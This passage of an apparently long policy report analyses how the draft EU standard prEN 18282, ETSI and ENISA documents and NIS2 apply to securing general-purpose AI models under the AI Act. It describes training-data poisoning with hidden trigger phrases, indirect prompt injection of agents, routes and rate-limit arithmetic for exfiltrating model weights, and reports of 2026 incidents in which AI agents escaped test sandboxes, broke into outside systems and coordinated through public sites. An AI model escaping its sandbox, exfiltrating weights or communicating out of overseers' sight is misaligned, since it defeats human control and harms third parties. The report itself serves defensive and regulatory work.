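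The text may not change much before then. A draft normally needs a second, formal vote after the enquiry, but in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed key AI standards to skip it if the enquiry vote is positive. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), comments are then left for the next version. It is unclear whether prEN 18282 will skip the formal vote. The Lithuanian entry still lists one as a later step, and the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes strict time limits for dealing with comments.

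After publication, prEN 18282 would become a harmonised standard only once the Commission had reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. The first standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management, gives some idea of how long this takes. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its application as a harmonised standard to 14 October, about three months later. If prEN 18282 took as long, it would become a harmonised standard in April 2027.

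The Commission's request for these standards expires on 28 February 2027, less than seven weeks after the forecast publication date. A delay might therefore require an extension, which the Commission has already granted once.

### How the method works

The draft's main requirements are in clauses 5 to 12. Clause 5 sets up the framework, and clauses 6 to 12 start with a company's description of its system and end with a documented set of tests. Suppose the example provider applies these requirements to the danger that a stranger plants text on public websites so that a secret phrase can later control the model.

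1. **Circumstances and assets (clause 6).** The provider describes how the system operates and lists what matters for its security. Here, that includes 15 trillion tokens of training data and the tools that collect it.
2. **Vulnerabilities (clause 7).** The collection tools accept pages that anyone could have written.
3. **Threats (clause 8).** An outsider could edit those pages or buy an old website that the tools still visit.
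4. **Risks (clause 9).** The provider considers how likely the attack is and how much harm it could do, then decides whether to accept the risk.
5. **Measures (clause 10).** The provider chooses measures under each of the article's five verbs.
6. **Testing (clause 11).** It could plant a harmless secret phrase in a small training run and see whether its defences find it.
7. **Documentation (clause 12).** It records each step, so that a reader can trace a measure back to the threat it addresses.

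For the planted text, prevention could mean collecting only from checked sources, and detection could mean searching for unusual patterns. The provider could respond by pausing training. To resolve the problem, it could return to a checkpoint from before the poisoned text and train again. The draft defines "control" as limiting or managing an attack's consequences over time. Here, that could mean blocking the model's access to sensitive tools until it passes new tests.

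Planning these steps early can affect how the provider manages its checkpoints. If poisoned text entered on day 60 of the 100-day run and nobody noticed until the end, the provider would have to repeat 40 days of training. If it had deleted nine in ten checkpoints, the remaining ones would be 2.5 days apart, so it might have to repeat up to 42.5 days. Having 360 fewer copies to protect is probably worth the risk of up to 2.5 extra days of training, but the provider should make that choice deliberately.

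### Clause-by-clause fit

The table shows how well each part of the draft would help meet Article 55(1)(d), although the draft was written for a different purpose.

| Part of the draft | Fit | What the provider has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 5: overall framework | Good | A Security Goal that names the attackers |
| Clause 6 and Annex D: circumstances and assets | Partial | Every stored copy of the weights, the encryption keys and the buildings |
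| Clause 7: vulnerabilities | Partial | Ordinary software flaws and excessive staff access |
| Clause 8: threats | Weak | Burglars, bribed employees, compromised suppliers and the model itself |
| Clause 9: risks | Weak | Harm that a thief could do with a stolen model |
| Clause 10.1: data poisoning | Good | Controls on employees who can change approved data |
| Clause 10.2: model poisoning | Good | Checks that nobody has altered the finished weights |
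| Clause 10.3: evasion | Partial | The Code's safety mitigations, since it treats jailbreaks under Commitment 5 |
| Clause 10.4: confidentiality attacks | Partial | Protection against theft from servers, disks and backups |
| Clause 10.5: model flaws | Partial | Checks on the software and machines around the model |
| Clause 10.6: generative AI | Partial | Limits on what AI agents can access |
| Clause 11: testing | Good for attacks on the AI | Attempts to break in and steal the weights |
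| Clause 12: documentation | Good | An explanation of how the measures meet the Security Goal |

Clause 10.6 is the part closest to the example provider's product, but it is only about a page long. The draft's definitions cover indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the AI later reads. Under the Code, this attack matters most for agents inside the company, because an agent logged in to the research cluster could read a web page with hidden instructions and act for an outside thief.

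Clause 11 includes acceptance criteria, and the draft's scope refers to "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure "adequately achieves" its goal. This language is promising for defining adequate security, but the draft has less than a page on acceptance criteria. That leaves little room for a pass mark for every attack, so providers will probably have to set many of their own. Clause 11 also deals with assumptions about what an attacker knows, whereas RAND's classes also cover an attacker's staff, time and money. After a test that assumes an expert attacker, the AI Office may still not know whether a crime syndicate could steal the model.

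### Why theft from a server is mostly outside the draft

The draft defines a confidentiality attack as one that compromises an AI system's confidentiality, "for instance" by extracting or reconstructing training data, model parameters or proprietary behaviour. The definition alone could cover copying the weights from a disk, but a note to it states that these attacks "exploit observable system outputs, responses, or interfaces". The note's three examples are model inversion, which reconstructs training data; membership inference, which reveals whether a particular record was in that data; and model extraction, which reconstructs the model.

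The definition clearly covers a thief who reconstructs the example provider's model by sending it millions of questions. It may not cover a thief who gets a better copy by taking a backup disk, because that theft doesn't require the model to answer anything.

One could still argue for the wider reading, because the draft's general definition of an attack includes attempts to "steal" an asset, and its definition of cybersecurity includes protecting a system's "security properties", not just its behaviour. The strongest evidence against this reading is in the introduction, which puts conventional cybersecurity for the supporting infrastructure outside the scope. DIN's entry for the project, which began in October 2024, describes the same limit. The limit is sensible, since other standards already cover data centres and passwords, but Article 55(1)(d) expressly includes the model's physical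 infrastructure.

RAND's list of ways to steal model weights shows how much this leaves out. Only five of its 38 attack vectors are in the category specific to AI. The other 33, such as stolen passwords, bribed staff and break-ins, would work against almost any valuable file. These counts don't show which attacks are most likely, but a company that prepared only for the five would still be easy to steal from.

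The definition of confidentiality attacks is more useful against distillation, which means copying a model's behaviour using its answers. The definition includes the reconstruction of "proprietary system behaviour", so a provider that decides to defend against distillation can use clause 10.4 to plan its measures.

### Alteration and theft cause different harm

Article 15(5) is mainly about keeping a system working as it should. If someone copies a recruitment tool without changing the original, the developer loses a trade secret, but applicants are no worse off because the original still assesses them in the same way.

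If someone copies the example provider's model, the original still works, but the copy is a danger even to people who have never used the provider's service. Article 55 therefore has to protect the public from a stolen model as well as protect the model from interference.

The draft's account of risk makes this difference worse. A note to its definition of cybersecurity risk refers to threats causing "harm to an organization", so a company that relied on the note could count only its own losses, as it could under ISO/IEC 27001. The introduction recognises harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, so a company can also count public harm. For clause 9, the example provider should therefore use the risk criteria it already applies under the Code.

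Article 15(5) and the Code also differ on who counts as an attacker. Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", which does not naturally describe an engineer with permission to use the weights and is even harder to apply to a model that copies itself. The Code counts both as insiders.

### Why a citation would not create a presumption for Article 55

Suppose the Commission cites the final standard in the Official Journal in April 2027, and the example provider follows every clause and claims a presumption of conformity with Article 55(1)(d). The claim would fail because of two texts.

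The first is the request to the standards bodies, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Its title limits it to high-risk AI systems, and it requests standards on Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43. Point 2.8 of its second annex, on cybersecurity, requires standards to "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(5)". The request never mentions Article 55 or general-purpose AI models.

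The second text is the draft itself, whose introduction gives Article 15(5) as its objective. Its foreword refers readers to Annex ZA for the relationship with EU law. The annex's title mentions the "essential requirements" that the standard aims to cover, and the request uses that term for Articles 9 to 15. Under the request, the annex must show which clauses correspond to which legal requirements and identify any relevant requirement that the standard leaves out.

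The Commission checks a finished standard against its original request, so it could not add Article 55 when it cites this standard. To cover Article 55, the Commission would need to issue a new or amended request, and the standards bodies would need to write clauses on stolen weights and physical infrastructure.

Principle 1 lets companies apply the draft to AI systems that are not high-risk, but this voluntary use does not extend the presumption of conformity to another article of the Act. The draft's definition of "provider" mentions general-purpose models, but the definition is copied from the Act and does not change the draft's legal effect.

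The presumption may be incomplete even for Article 15(5), because the article begins with a general duty to resist attacks and the draft covers only AI-specific security. The request also requires standards to take account of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, and of work by another standards body, ETSI. The Commission may accept that other standards will cover general security, or it may limit what the citation covers.

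Signatories of the Code should still be able to rely on it under Article 55(2) after prEN 18282 is published, because the standard covers none of the Article 55 duties.

A standard for Article 55 is probably years away. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC postponed new AI projects outside the existing request until they had finished the enquiries for the requested standards. If prEN 18282 appears in January 2027, it will have taken about 27 months. At that pace, an Article 55 standard started in January 2027 would be finished around April 2029.

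### What to borrow and what to add

The example provider should use four parts of the draft now.

Annex D, a mandatory part of the draft, covers AI-specific assets. The provider can compare its own inventory with the annex to find assets it missed. It should not remove assets just because the annex omits them, since a building or an ordinary administrator account may matter as much as anything specific to AI.

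Under Appendix 4 of the Code, signatories check training data for tampering. The draft standard's poisoning measures also cover data that a model looks up while answering, and their five verbs require a company to plan for an attack that gets past the first check. Clause 10.2 will be especially useful to a company that builds on a model it has downloaded.

Clause 11.6 covers confidentiality testing. To test for extraction, the example provider could give hired testers 1,000 accounts and ask them to copy the model's abilities. At 100 tokens a second per account, they would collect 360 million tokens in an hour or 8.6 billion in a day. The provider could set a pass mark of detecting and blocking the testers within an hour, then judge whether the answers already collected were enough to train a useful copy.

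The documentation structure in Clause 12 has separate headings for circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats, risks, and measures and testing. With the Security Goal added at the start, these headings would make a clear outline for the provider's internal security file. The instructions for use are less relevant to theft, but they can help customers who build high-risk systems on the model and have their own duty under Article 15.

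The provider should not adopt the draft's rule on alternatives. Principle 3 allows a company to use different measures when a technique is not "reasonably attainable", as long as it can justify them. The Code is stricter because it requires any replacement to achieve the same objective as the default measure.

The provider must get everything else from other sources. ISO/IEC 27001 can supply much of the conventional security, and Annex B of the draft recommends including AI in a company's information security management system. Even with both standards, the provider would still need confidential computing, sandboxes, limits on outgoing data, security terms in its hosting contracts and a team of skilled attackers who try to steal the weights.

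The provider can mention the draft in its Model Report as guidance it has used, but should identify it as the May 2026 draft and list the clauses it applied. The cover page carries a warning not to refer to the draft as a European Standard, and the AI Office could fairly object if the provider described itself in the report as "compliant with EN 18282" before that standard exists.

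## Using ETSI and ENISA documents as European baselines

The draft prEN 18282 may not be final until 2027, but Europe already has a published AI security standard. ETSI, which the EU recognises as a standards body alongside CEN and CENELEC, issued EN 304 223 in December 2025 as a baseline of minimum measures for companies that build or run AI. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has published guidance on AI and on the NIS2 Directive, which binds many of the companies that host models. The example provider can build on these documents, but following them would not show that it can stop a crime syndicate from stealing its weights.

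### From a British code to a European standard

EN 304 223 began as a voluntary UK code, the *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (DSIT, 2025). The UK's technology department, DSIT, published it after a public call for views in summer 2024 and planned to submit it to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. ETSI published its version, TS 104 223, in April 2025. ETSI (2025) announced 13 principles and 72 "trackable principles", the latter called provisions in the specification.

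ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) keeps the same structure and largely the same wording. The main change is its status. SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* reports that national standards organisations voted to approve it. They had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it nationally and withdraw any conflicting standards. National adoption doesn't oblige any company to follow it.

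### What EN 304 223 requires

The 13 principles cover five phases: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. Most provisions apply to particular roles, and one company can hold several of them. The example provider is a "Developer" because it created the model, a "System Operator" because it runs its own interface, and a "Data Custodian" because it controls the training data. The cloud marketplace is also a System Operator.

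In ETSI standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a "shall" and 23 contain only a "should". The table sorts the provisions that matter most for protecting a model.

| Subject | "Shall" | "Should" |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Keep an inventory of assets; track and secure them; give confidential weights "proportionate protections" | Check that answers don't let users reverse-engineer the model; be able to restore a known good state |
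| Training infrastructure | Control access to models, data and training pipelines; separate development environments; test incident and recovery plans | Make cloud contracts support these requirements |
| Supply chain | Secure the software supply chain; assess outside components and suppliers; re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Ensure that suppliers follow the standard |
| Testing and monitoring | Test security before release; log system and user actions | Use independent testers; analyse the logs |

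Only one provision, 5.2.1-4.2, mentions model weights, and the standard does not define "proportionate". Under another provision, System Operators choose controls partly by cost, "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". A company could therefore consider only its own losses from a theft when choosing controls, as it could under ISO/IEC 27001.

The standard recommends, but does not require, some of the best protections against theft. A company could therefore log every action without looking for suspicious ones, have only its own staff test its security, and still meet the requirements. The standard also has no provisions on guards, locked server rooms or background checks, although Article 55 expressly covers physical infrastructure.

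Two requirements help fill gaps in ISO/IEC 27001. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and the company must assess the risks of granting them. The example provider therefore could not give a coding agent an engineer's full account.

Under the other requirement, developers must document where publicly sourced training data came from and how they obtained and used it. They should record at least the source, such as the web address, and the date and time of collection. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". With these records, the example provider could check whether a poisoned page was in its 15 trillion tokens of training data. If it also recorded when the model trained on each batch, it could find the last checkpoint saved before the model trained on that page.

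### The implementation guide and the missing test

ETSI's *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (TR 104 128, 2025) gives examples for each provision. One scenario is a company that, much like the example provider, develops a large language model and sells access through an interface. The guide suggests that this company keep its weights in isolated storage, encrypt them, restrict access by role, require multi-factor authentication and set alerts for unusual access.

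Some examples are specific enough to copy, such as fixing critical flaws in third-party software within 48 hours. Others leave the difficult decision to the company. The suggested rate limit for customers is "X requests per minute per user", and "regularly" can mean anything from continuously to once a year, depending on the risk.

The guide was written for the April 2025 specification and excludes advice on verifying conformity. A companion document, TS 104 216, is meant to cover verification. It was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*. ETSI has also published TS 104 008, a method for automated, continuous assessment of AI systems. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that keep changing. Continuous checks would help cover the time between yearly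 audits, but their value is limited by the quality of the requirements they check.

ETSI's newer *Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026) comes closer to addressing the protection of weights in use. It is for designers of the machines that run AI in data centres, and it covers AI assets in storage, in transmission and during processing, as well as the isolation of AI chips. An annex describes confidential computing. The example provider doesn't design its cluster, but it can ask the host which of these requirements the machines meet.

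### ENISA's framework for AI

ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* (2023) is broader and older. ENISA developed it after the Commission asked for help identifying security practices and national requirements for AI. It is meant for both national authorities and companies, and has three layers: general security for the computers that host AI, measures specific to AI, and measures for particular sectors such as health.

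The first layer is a useful reminder that an AI system depends on ordinary servers and networks, which prEN 18282 mostly leaves out. But the framework mainly organises existing good practice. It predates the AI Act and does not set a level of protection for a systemic-risk model. A provider can use it to check its security plan for missing topics, but will find few numerical thresholds or pass/fail criteria to adopt.

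### Which companies NIS2 binds

NIS2, adopted in 2022, requires companies in listed sectors to manage risks to their networks and information systems. The list includes cloud companies, data-centre operators, content delivery networks, companies that manage other businesses' IT, online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. It generally applies to companies that serve the EU and are at least medium-sized, which broadly means 50 or more staff or over €10 million in turnover.

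Developing an AI model is not on the list, so NIS2 doesn't bind a company just because it is a model provider. It may still apply because of how the company sells the model. The directive defines a cloud computing service as one that gives customers "on-demand administration" of, and broad remote access to, a flexible pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals include software sold as a service. A customer who only sends prompts administers very little, so the case for treating a simple chatbot as a cloud service is weak. The case is stronger if customers reserve computing capacity or run their own fine-tuned versions of the model. A chatbot that searches the whole web might also be covered as a search engine.

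The example provider's hosts are easier to classify, since renting out a cluster is either a cloud or a data-centre service. NIS2's recitals exclude a data centre that a company runs only for its own purposes, so a provider that moved its weights from a rented cluster into its own building might take them outside NIS2, though Article 55 of the AI Act would still apply.

### What NIS2 adds

The Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets out detailed security requirements for cloud, data-centre and other digital companies in 13 areas, including suppliers, staff, access control, encryption, asset management and physical security. ENISA's technical guidance of June 2025 explains these requirements, maps them to existing standards and gives examples of evidence that a company meets them. The guidance isn't binding, but the example provider can use its lists of evidence to decide what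 to request from a host.

NIS2 also requires a company's management to approve and oversee its security measures, and gives national authorities the power to inspect premises and order audits. This partly makes up for the AI Office's reliance on documents, because a national authority may be able to enter the data centre that holds a model's weights. However, the authority would check only the host's compliance with NIS2.

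The host also has to judge what protection is proportionate, and it may not know that one customer's files could endanger the public. If it thinks the example provider is an ordinary software company, it will probably protect the cluster accordingly. The provider should tell the host which attackers it expects and put the necessary protection in the contract. NIS2 does not give customers a general right to see a host's audit reports, so the contract has to grant that right too.

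NIS2 can also affect a model provider through its customers. A bank or hospital covered by the directive must consider the security of its direct suppliers, and may ask the provider for evidence of its security before buying access to the model. Those customers will care most about their own data and reliable service, so satisfying them may do little to protect the model's weights.

### How the documents compare

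| Document | Does it name an attacker to stop? | Does it protect weights as such? | Can an auditor test it? | Legal effect under Article 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | No, only types of attack | In one provision | Partly: whether measures exist, but seldom whether they are strong enough | None |
| TR 104 128 | No | Yes, through examples | Not by itself | None |
| ENISA's AI framework | No | Only as part of the AI system | Partly, as a checklist | None |
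| NIS2 and its implementing regulation | No, they cover hazards of all kinds | No | Yes, for the companies they bind | None, though they bind many hosts |
| ENISA's NIS2 guidance | No | No | Yes, using its examples of evidence | None |

EN 304 223's entry in the last column reflects that, although it is a full European standard, it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, which it lists only as background reading. The catalogue entry from the Estonian standards body EVS, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), gives "None" under directives or regulations. Because the standard is not harmonised, its publication did not end providers' right to rely on the Code.

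The documents can still serve as evidence, both in a signatory's Model Report and when a provider outside the Code has to make its own case for compliance.

### Whether baselines help

A baseline has the advantage of wide agreement. The AI Office would find it easier to criticise a provider for lacking an asset inventory, which national standards bodies across Europe have endorsed, than for lacking a measure that RAND's experts disagreed about. Many of the requirements are also easy to check, such as whether a company has published a policy for reporting security flaws.

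Smaller firms can also use these baselines. ETSI's standards are free to download, and Help Net Security's *13 core principles to strengthen AI cybersecurity* (2025) reported that the implementation guide would be aimed particularly at small and medium-sized companies. This matters more if, as the Code's drafters feared, hundreds of models pass the compute threshold. A new provider with a small security team could start from the 72 provisions without first paying a consultant to write a plan.

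The argument against using these documents as baselines is that they were written with ordinary AI products in mind. The ETSI guide's scenarios include a shop's chatbot, a council's planning assistant and a tool that advises farmers. Even in the scenario for large language models, the guide often just refers readers to its fraud-detection example, including for access controls and alerts. Controls that are proportionate for a fraud detector may be much too weak for a systemic-risk model. The guide lists loss of intellectual property, exposure of confidential information and breaches of regulation as the risks of stolen weights, but does not mention what a thief could do with the model.

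Given this objection, meeting every requirement in a baseline is only weak evidence, not proof, that a provider's security is adequate. Failing a basic requirement is still good evidence that the security is inadequate, so the AI Office should use EN 304 223 as a quick test for finding poor security.

### Where the floor stops for the example provider

The example provider should meet all 49 mandatory provisions that apply to it. It should also treat four recommendations as mandatory: independent testing, log analysis, suitable cloud contracts and checks for reverse engineering. It then needs to compare the result with its Security Goal. The table shows several routes a crime syndicate could take to the weights.

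| What the syndicate tries | What the baselines provide | What the goal still requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tricks an engineer into revealing a password | Staff training and access controls; multi-factor authentication in the guide | Hardware security keys that don't work on fake sites |
| Moves from the office network to the weights | Separate environments and minimal permissions | Machines reserved for weights and a second independent layer of defence |
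| Bribes an administrator | Logs of user actions | Background checks and two approvals for every full copy |
| Reads weights in a running server's memory | No specific measure in EN 304 223; ETSI's platform specification covers processing | Confidential computing, or another control that keeps the host's administrators out |
| Sends the weights out over the network | Controls on the customer interface, such as rate limits | A cap on all outgoing data, including 20 gigabytes a year for researchers |
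| Takes a disk from the data centre | The host's physical security under NIS2 | Encryption keys held outside the host's control, and inspections |

The baselines are most useful for keeping outsiders out. They protect much less once an attacker has a working login, a paid accomplice or control of a server. A crime syndicate with months to prepare may well obtain one of these.

A provider can follow the baseline on rate limits and still miss the baseline's goal. Suppose it replaces the guide's "X" with 60 requests a minute per account, and each answer contains up to 1,000 tokens. An intruder who controlled the model's servers could then send out the full weights through 100 accounts in about 58 days without any account exceeding its limit. A useful limit has to be based on the size of the weights and the time the provider needs to detect a theft, but EN 304 223 doesn't require providers to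 consider either.

The mandatory provisions of EN 304 223 roughly correspond to SL1 and parts of SL2 on RAND's scale, although the standard also covers data poisoning and other attacks outside that scale. The example provider should therefore budget separately for most of the SL3 measures, even if an auditor finds that it meets every requirement in the standard.

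## Handling and reporting a security breach

Even if a provider has strong defences, an intruder may reach its model weights or a model may leave its test environment. Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act then requires the provider to document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

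### Whether stolen weights are a serious incident

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the definition in Article 3(49) of the Act. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
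- serious harm to property or the environment

Theft of weights is not on the list. If a thief has copied a model but not yet used it, the provider could argue that it has nothing to report. The theft could count as serious harm to property because the weights lose much of their commercial value, although the provider still has its own copy.

The Code is much clearer. Commitment 9, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, sets a deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", including the exfiltration of model weights by a person or by the model itself. The glossary defines exfiltration as "access or transfer", so opening the weight files counts even if the intruder doesn't copy them. A signatory could object that the glossary gives priority to the Act's own definitions. That would be a weak excuse for breaking a specific commitment, although it might matter in a dispute over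 a fine.

A provider that hasn't signed the Code has more room to argue that a theft isn't reportable, but it should still report one. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes indirect harm, so the theft could become reportable as soon as someone uses the stolen model to cause a disaster, and by then a warning would be of little use.

Neither text defines when a cybersecurity breach counts as serious. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, but the guidance expressly excludes Article 55(1)(c). The example provider therefore needs its own rule. It could treat as serious any unauthorised access to readable weights, any loss of the keys that decrypt the weights, and any case where an agent enters an outside system without permission.

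### Deadlines and contents of the reports

The Code's deadline for the initial report depends on what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | Deadline for the initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

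These are probably calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. The count starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model led to the breach is enough to start it, so the signatory cannot wait for a complete investigation.

The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the signatory's response, and any action the signatory recommends to the authorities. If the signatory does not yet have some of this information, it notes that in the report. A root-cause analysis and any related patterns from monitoring, such as earlier near misses, can follow.

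The signatory must then send an interim report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the records for at least five years. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to reduce the related systemic risks. The words "if possible" allow a signatory to close a case while a thief still has the model's weights, instead of having to send interim reports indefinitely.

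The reporting deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of a breach, so a company with poor monitoring gets more time than one that notices the breach at once. The Code partly corrects for this by requiring signatories to look for incidents in media reports, research papers and social media, and to help outsiders report them. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this principle will hold in practice.

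That doubt could discourage companies from reporting. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026) reports a warning from the business professor Timothy Laseter that companies may hide problems if reporting automatically leads to punishment. The AI Office can reduce this risk by counting a prompt, honest report in the provider's favour. It should not promise immunity, because a careless company could then escape the consequences just by reporting.

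### When the Model Report needs an update

An incident report describes what happened, while the Model Report explains why the model's risks are acceptable. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory with reasonable grounds to believe this explanation no longer holds must update the Model Report. The measure's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving the signatory's own model or a similar one.

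A failed theft can therefore require an update even if it requires no incident report. Another company's breach can also require an update. If the example provider tests its agents in the kind of environment that failed at a competitor, it should check whether its Model Report relies on that environment.

The signatory must repeat its full risk assessment and finish the update within a "reasonable" time. It must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of management approving it. A signatory acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim version without delay.

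### Notices under other EU laws

A report to the AI Office does not replace notices under other laws, and some of those are due sooner.

- **Data protection.** Under the GDPR, a company normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* points out that this duty is the same when the attacker is an AI agent. Stolen customer logs are the obvious case, but a model may also have memorised personal data.
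- **NIS2.** A cloud or data-centre company that the directive covers must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. The host of the example provider's cluster may therefore have to report before the provider does.
- **The Cyber Resilience Act.** This law may apply if attackers exploit software that the provider distributes, such as a desktop application. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning of actively exploited flaws and severe incidents within 24 hours.

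The provider should keep one agreed record of the facts and base every notice on it, so that the authorities do not receive conflicting accounts.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into some of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data sets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI identified them as its own on 21 July. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests.

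Commission officials said on 31 July that both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. For OpenAI, this presumably means before its own announcement. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' role only after Hugging Face's disclosure, so a notice by 21 July would have met the Code's five-day deadline. The officials' remarks do not show whether that notice contained everything an initial report requires.

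Outside researchers revealed another case. Between 11 May and 2 July, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used a German wiki to exchange messages and results. A Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when the Commission received it (ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026)).

OpenAI's agents reportedly used RubyGems, a developer platform, to communicate before the Hugging Face breach. The Commission told the news site Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal report (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). This does not prove that OpenAI broke the rules, because the threshold for reporting is unclear. On the wiki case, which OpenAI did report, The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed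 an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model misbehaves but causes no measurable harm.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a Euronews report that the AI Office judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient, and sent formal information requests. As of mid-October, the Commission had not announced any finding that either company had breached the Act.

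### Whether the Act covers an escape during testing

The AI Act does not cover testing and development before a model reaches the market (Article 2(8)). Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the breach therefore probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the breach reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

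The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including the companies' testing, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this did not give companies enough legal certainty. A Commission official also said that the Act can apply if an escaped model affects the EU market, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*.

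The official's argument is attractive, but Article 2(8) depends on when an activity takes place and does not mention its effects. The exception for testing in real-world conditions gives the Commission a better argument, since the models acted on live systems, though a company could answer that it never intended such a test. The Commission treats all versions from one large training run as the same model, so it could also ask whether the escaped model came from the same run as a model already on sale. OpenAI has said that the main model involved was an unreleased research model, but that leaves the question open.

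Signatories have less room to object, because they promised in Commitment 9 to report incidents from the entire model lifecycle, whatever Article 2(8) excludes.

### A failure of security, risk mitigation or both

If the Act applies, all these incidents raise questions about risk mitigation under Article 55(1)(b). The Code's list of systemic risks includes loss of control and cyberattacks, and an agent that breaks into another company involves both.

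The case under Article 55(1)(d) is harder to make, because the reports describe harm to outsiders rather than theft of weights. But sandboxes are the Code's default protection against self-exfiltration, so a sandbox failure is evidence of weak security even if the model never tries to copy itself.

The evidence of a cybersecurity failure is strongest for the Hugging Face breach, since Mondaq reports that the models moved through OpenAI's internal research systems to get there. A security team would call it a breach if an employee did that without permission. OpenAI could still defend its security by showing that a separate barrier kept the weights protected. Anthropic's incidents mainly suggest a failure of risk mitigation, unless the misconfiguration that connected its test environments to the internet also gave the models a route to the weights.

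The researchers counted 14,666 edits on the German wiki. If each edit could carry 100 kilobytes (an invented figure), the edits could have moved about 1.5 gigabytes, less than 0.1% of the example provider's weights. Such a channel is almost useless for stealing the model, but a single edit could hold a page of the provider's research.

A failure is also more serious if the company missed earlier warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team saw models reaching the internet in late May, and that an alert in June did not stop the evaluation. A company that has missed a warning will find it harder to deny negligence. The example provider should give the person who receives such an alert the power to stop the test.

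### What can be done after someone copies the weights

Nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of stolen model weights, because the thief can make more within minutes. The weights also keep working whatever the company does to its own systems, so it cannot cancel them as it would a stolen password.

The provider should first disconnect the affected machines, disable the accounts the intruder used and replace every key the intruder could have reached. A stolen copy of the model that is encrypted is useless to the intruder as long as its key stays secret, but if the copy is readable, new keys protect only what has not been stolen. The provider should save the logs before rebuilding any machines, because it needs them to work out which version of the model was stolen.

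Investigators can try to trace copies of a stolen model by searching model-hosting sites and criminal forums, and by testing suspicious services with questions to which the model gives distinctive answers. Takedown requests can keep the files away from casual users, though probably not from determined criminals.

The provider should warn the police, the hosts, other developers and anyone the model could be used to attack. If the stolen model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the provider can use its own copy to help software makers find and fix those flaws before attackers exploit them.

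The provider's public service also needs stronger defences, because someone with the weights can test jailbreaks in private until one works and then use it on the public model. The provider should retrain its filters and watch for unfamiliar attacks.

These steps can reduce the harm, but they cannot make leaked weights secret again. A company can balance spending on prevention against spending on recovery for most assets, but there is almost no way to recover from a leak of weights. Most of the budget should therefore go towards keeping the weights on secure systems and stopping any unauthorised transfer before it finishes.

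### Known leaks and thefts

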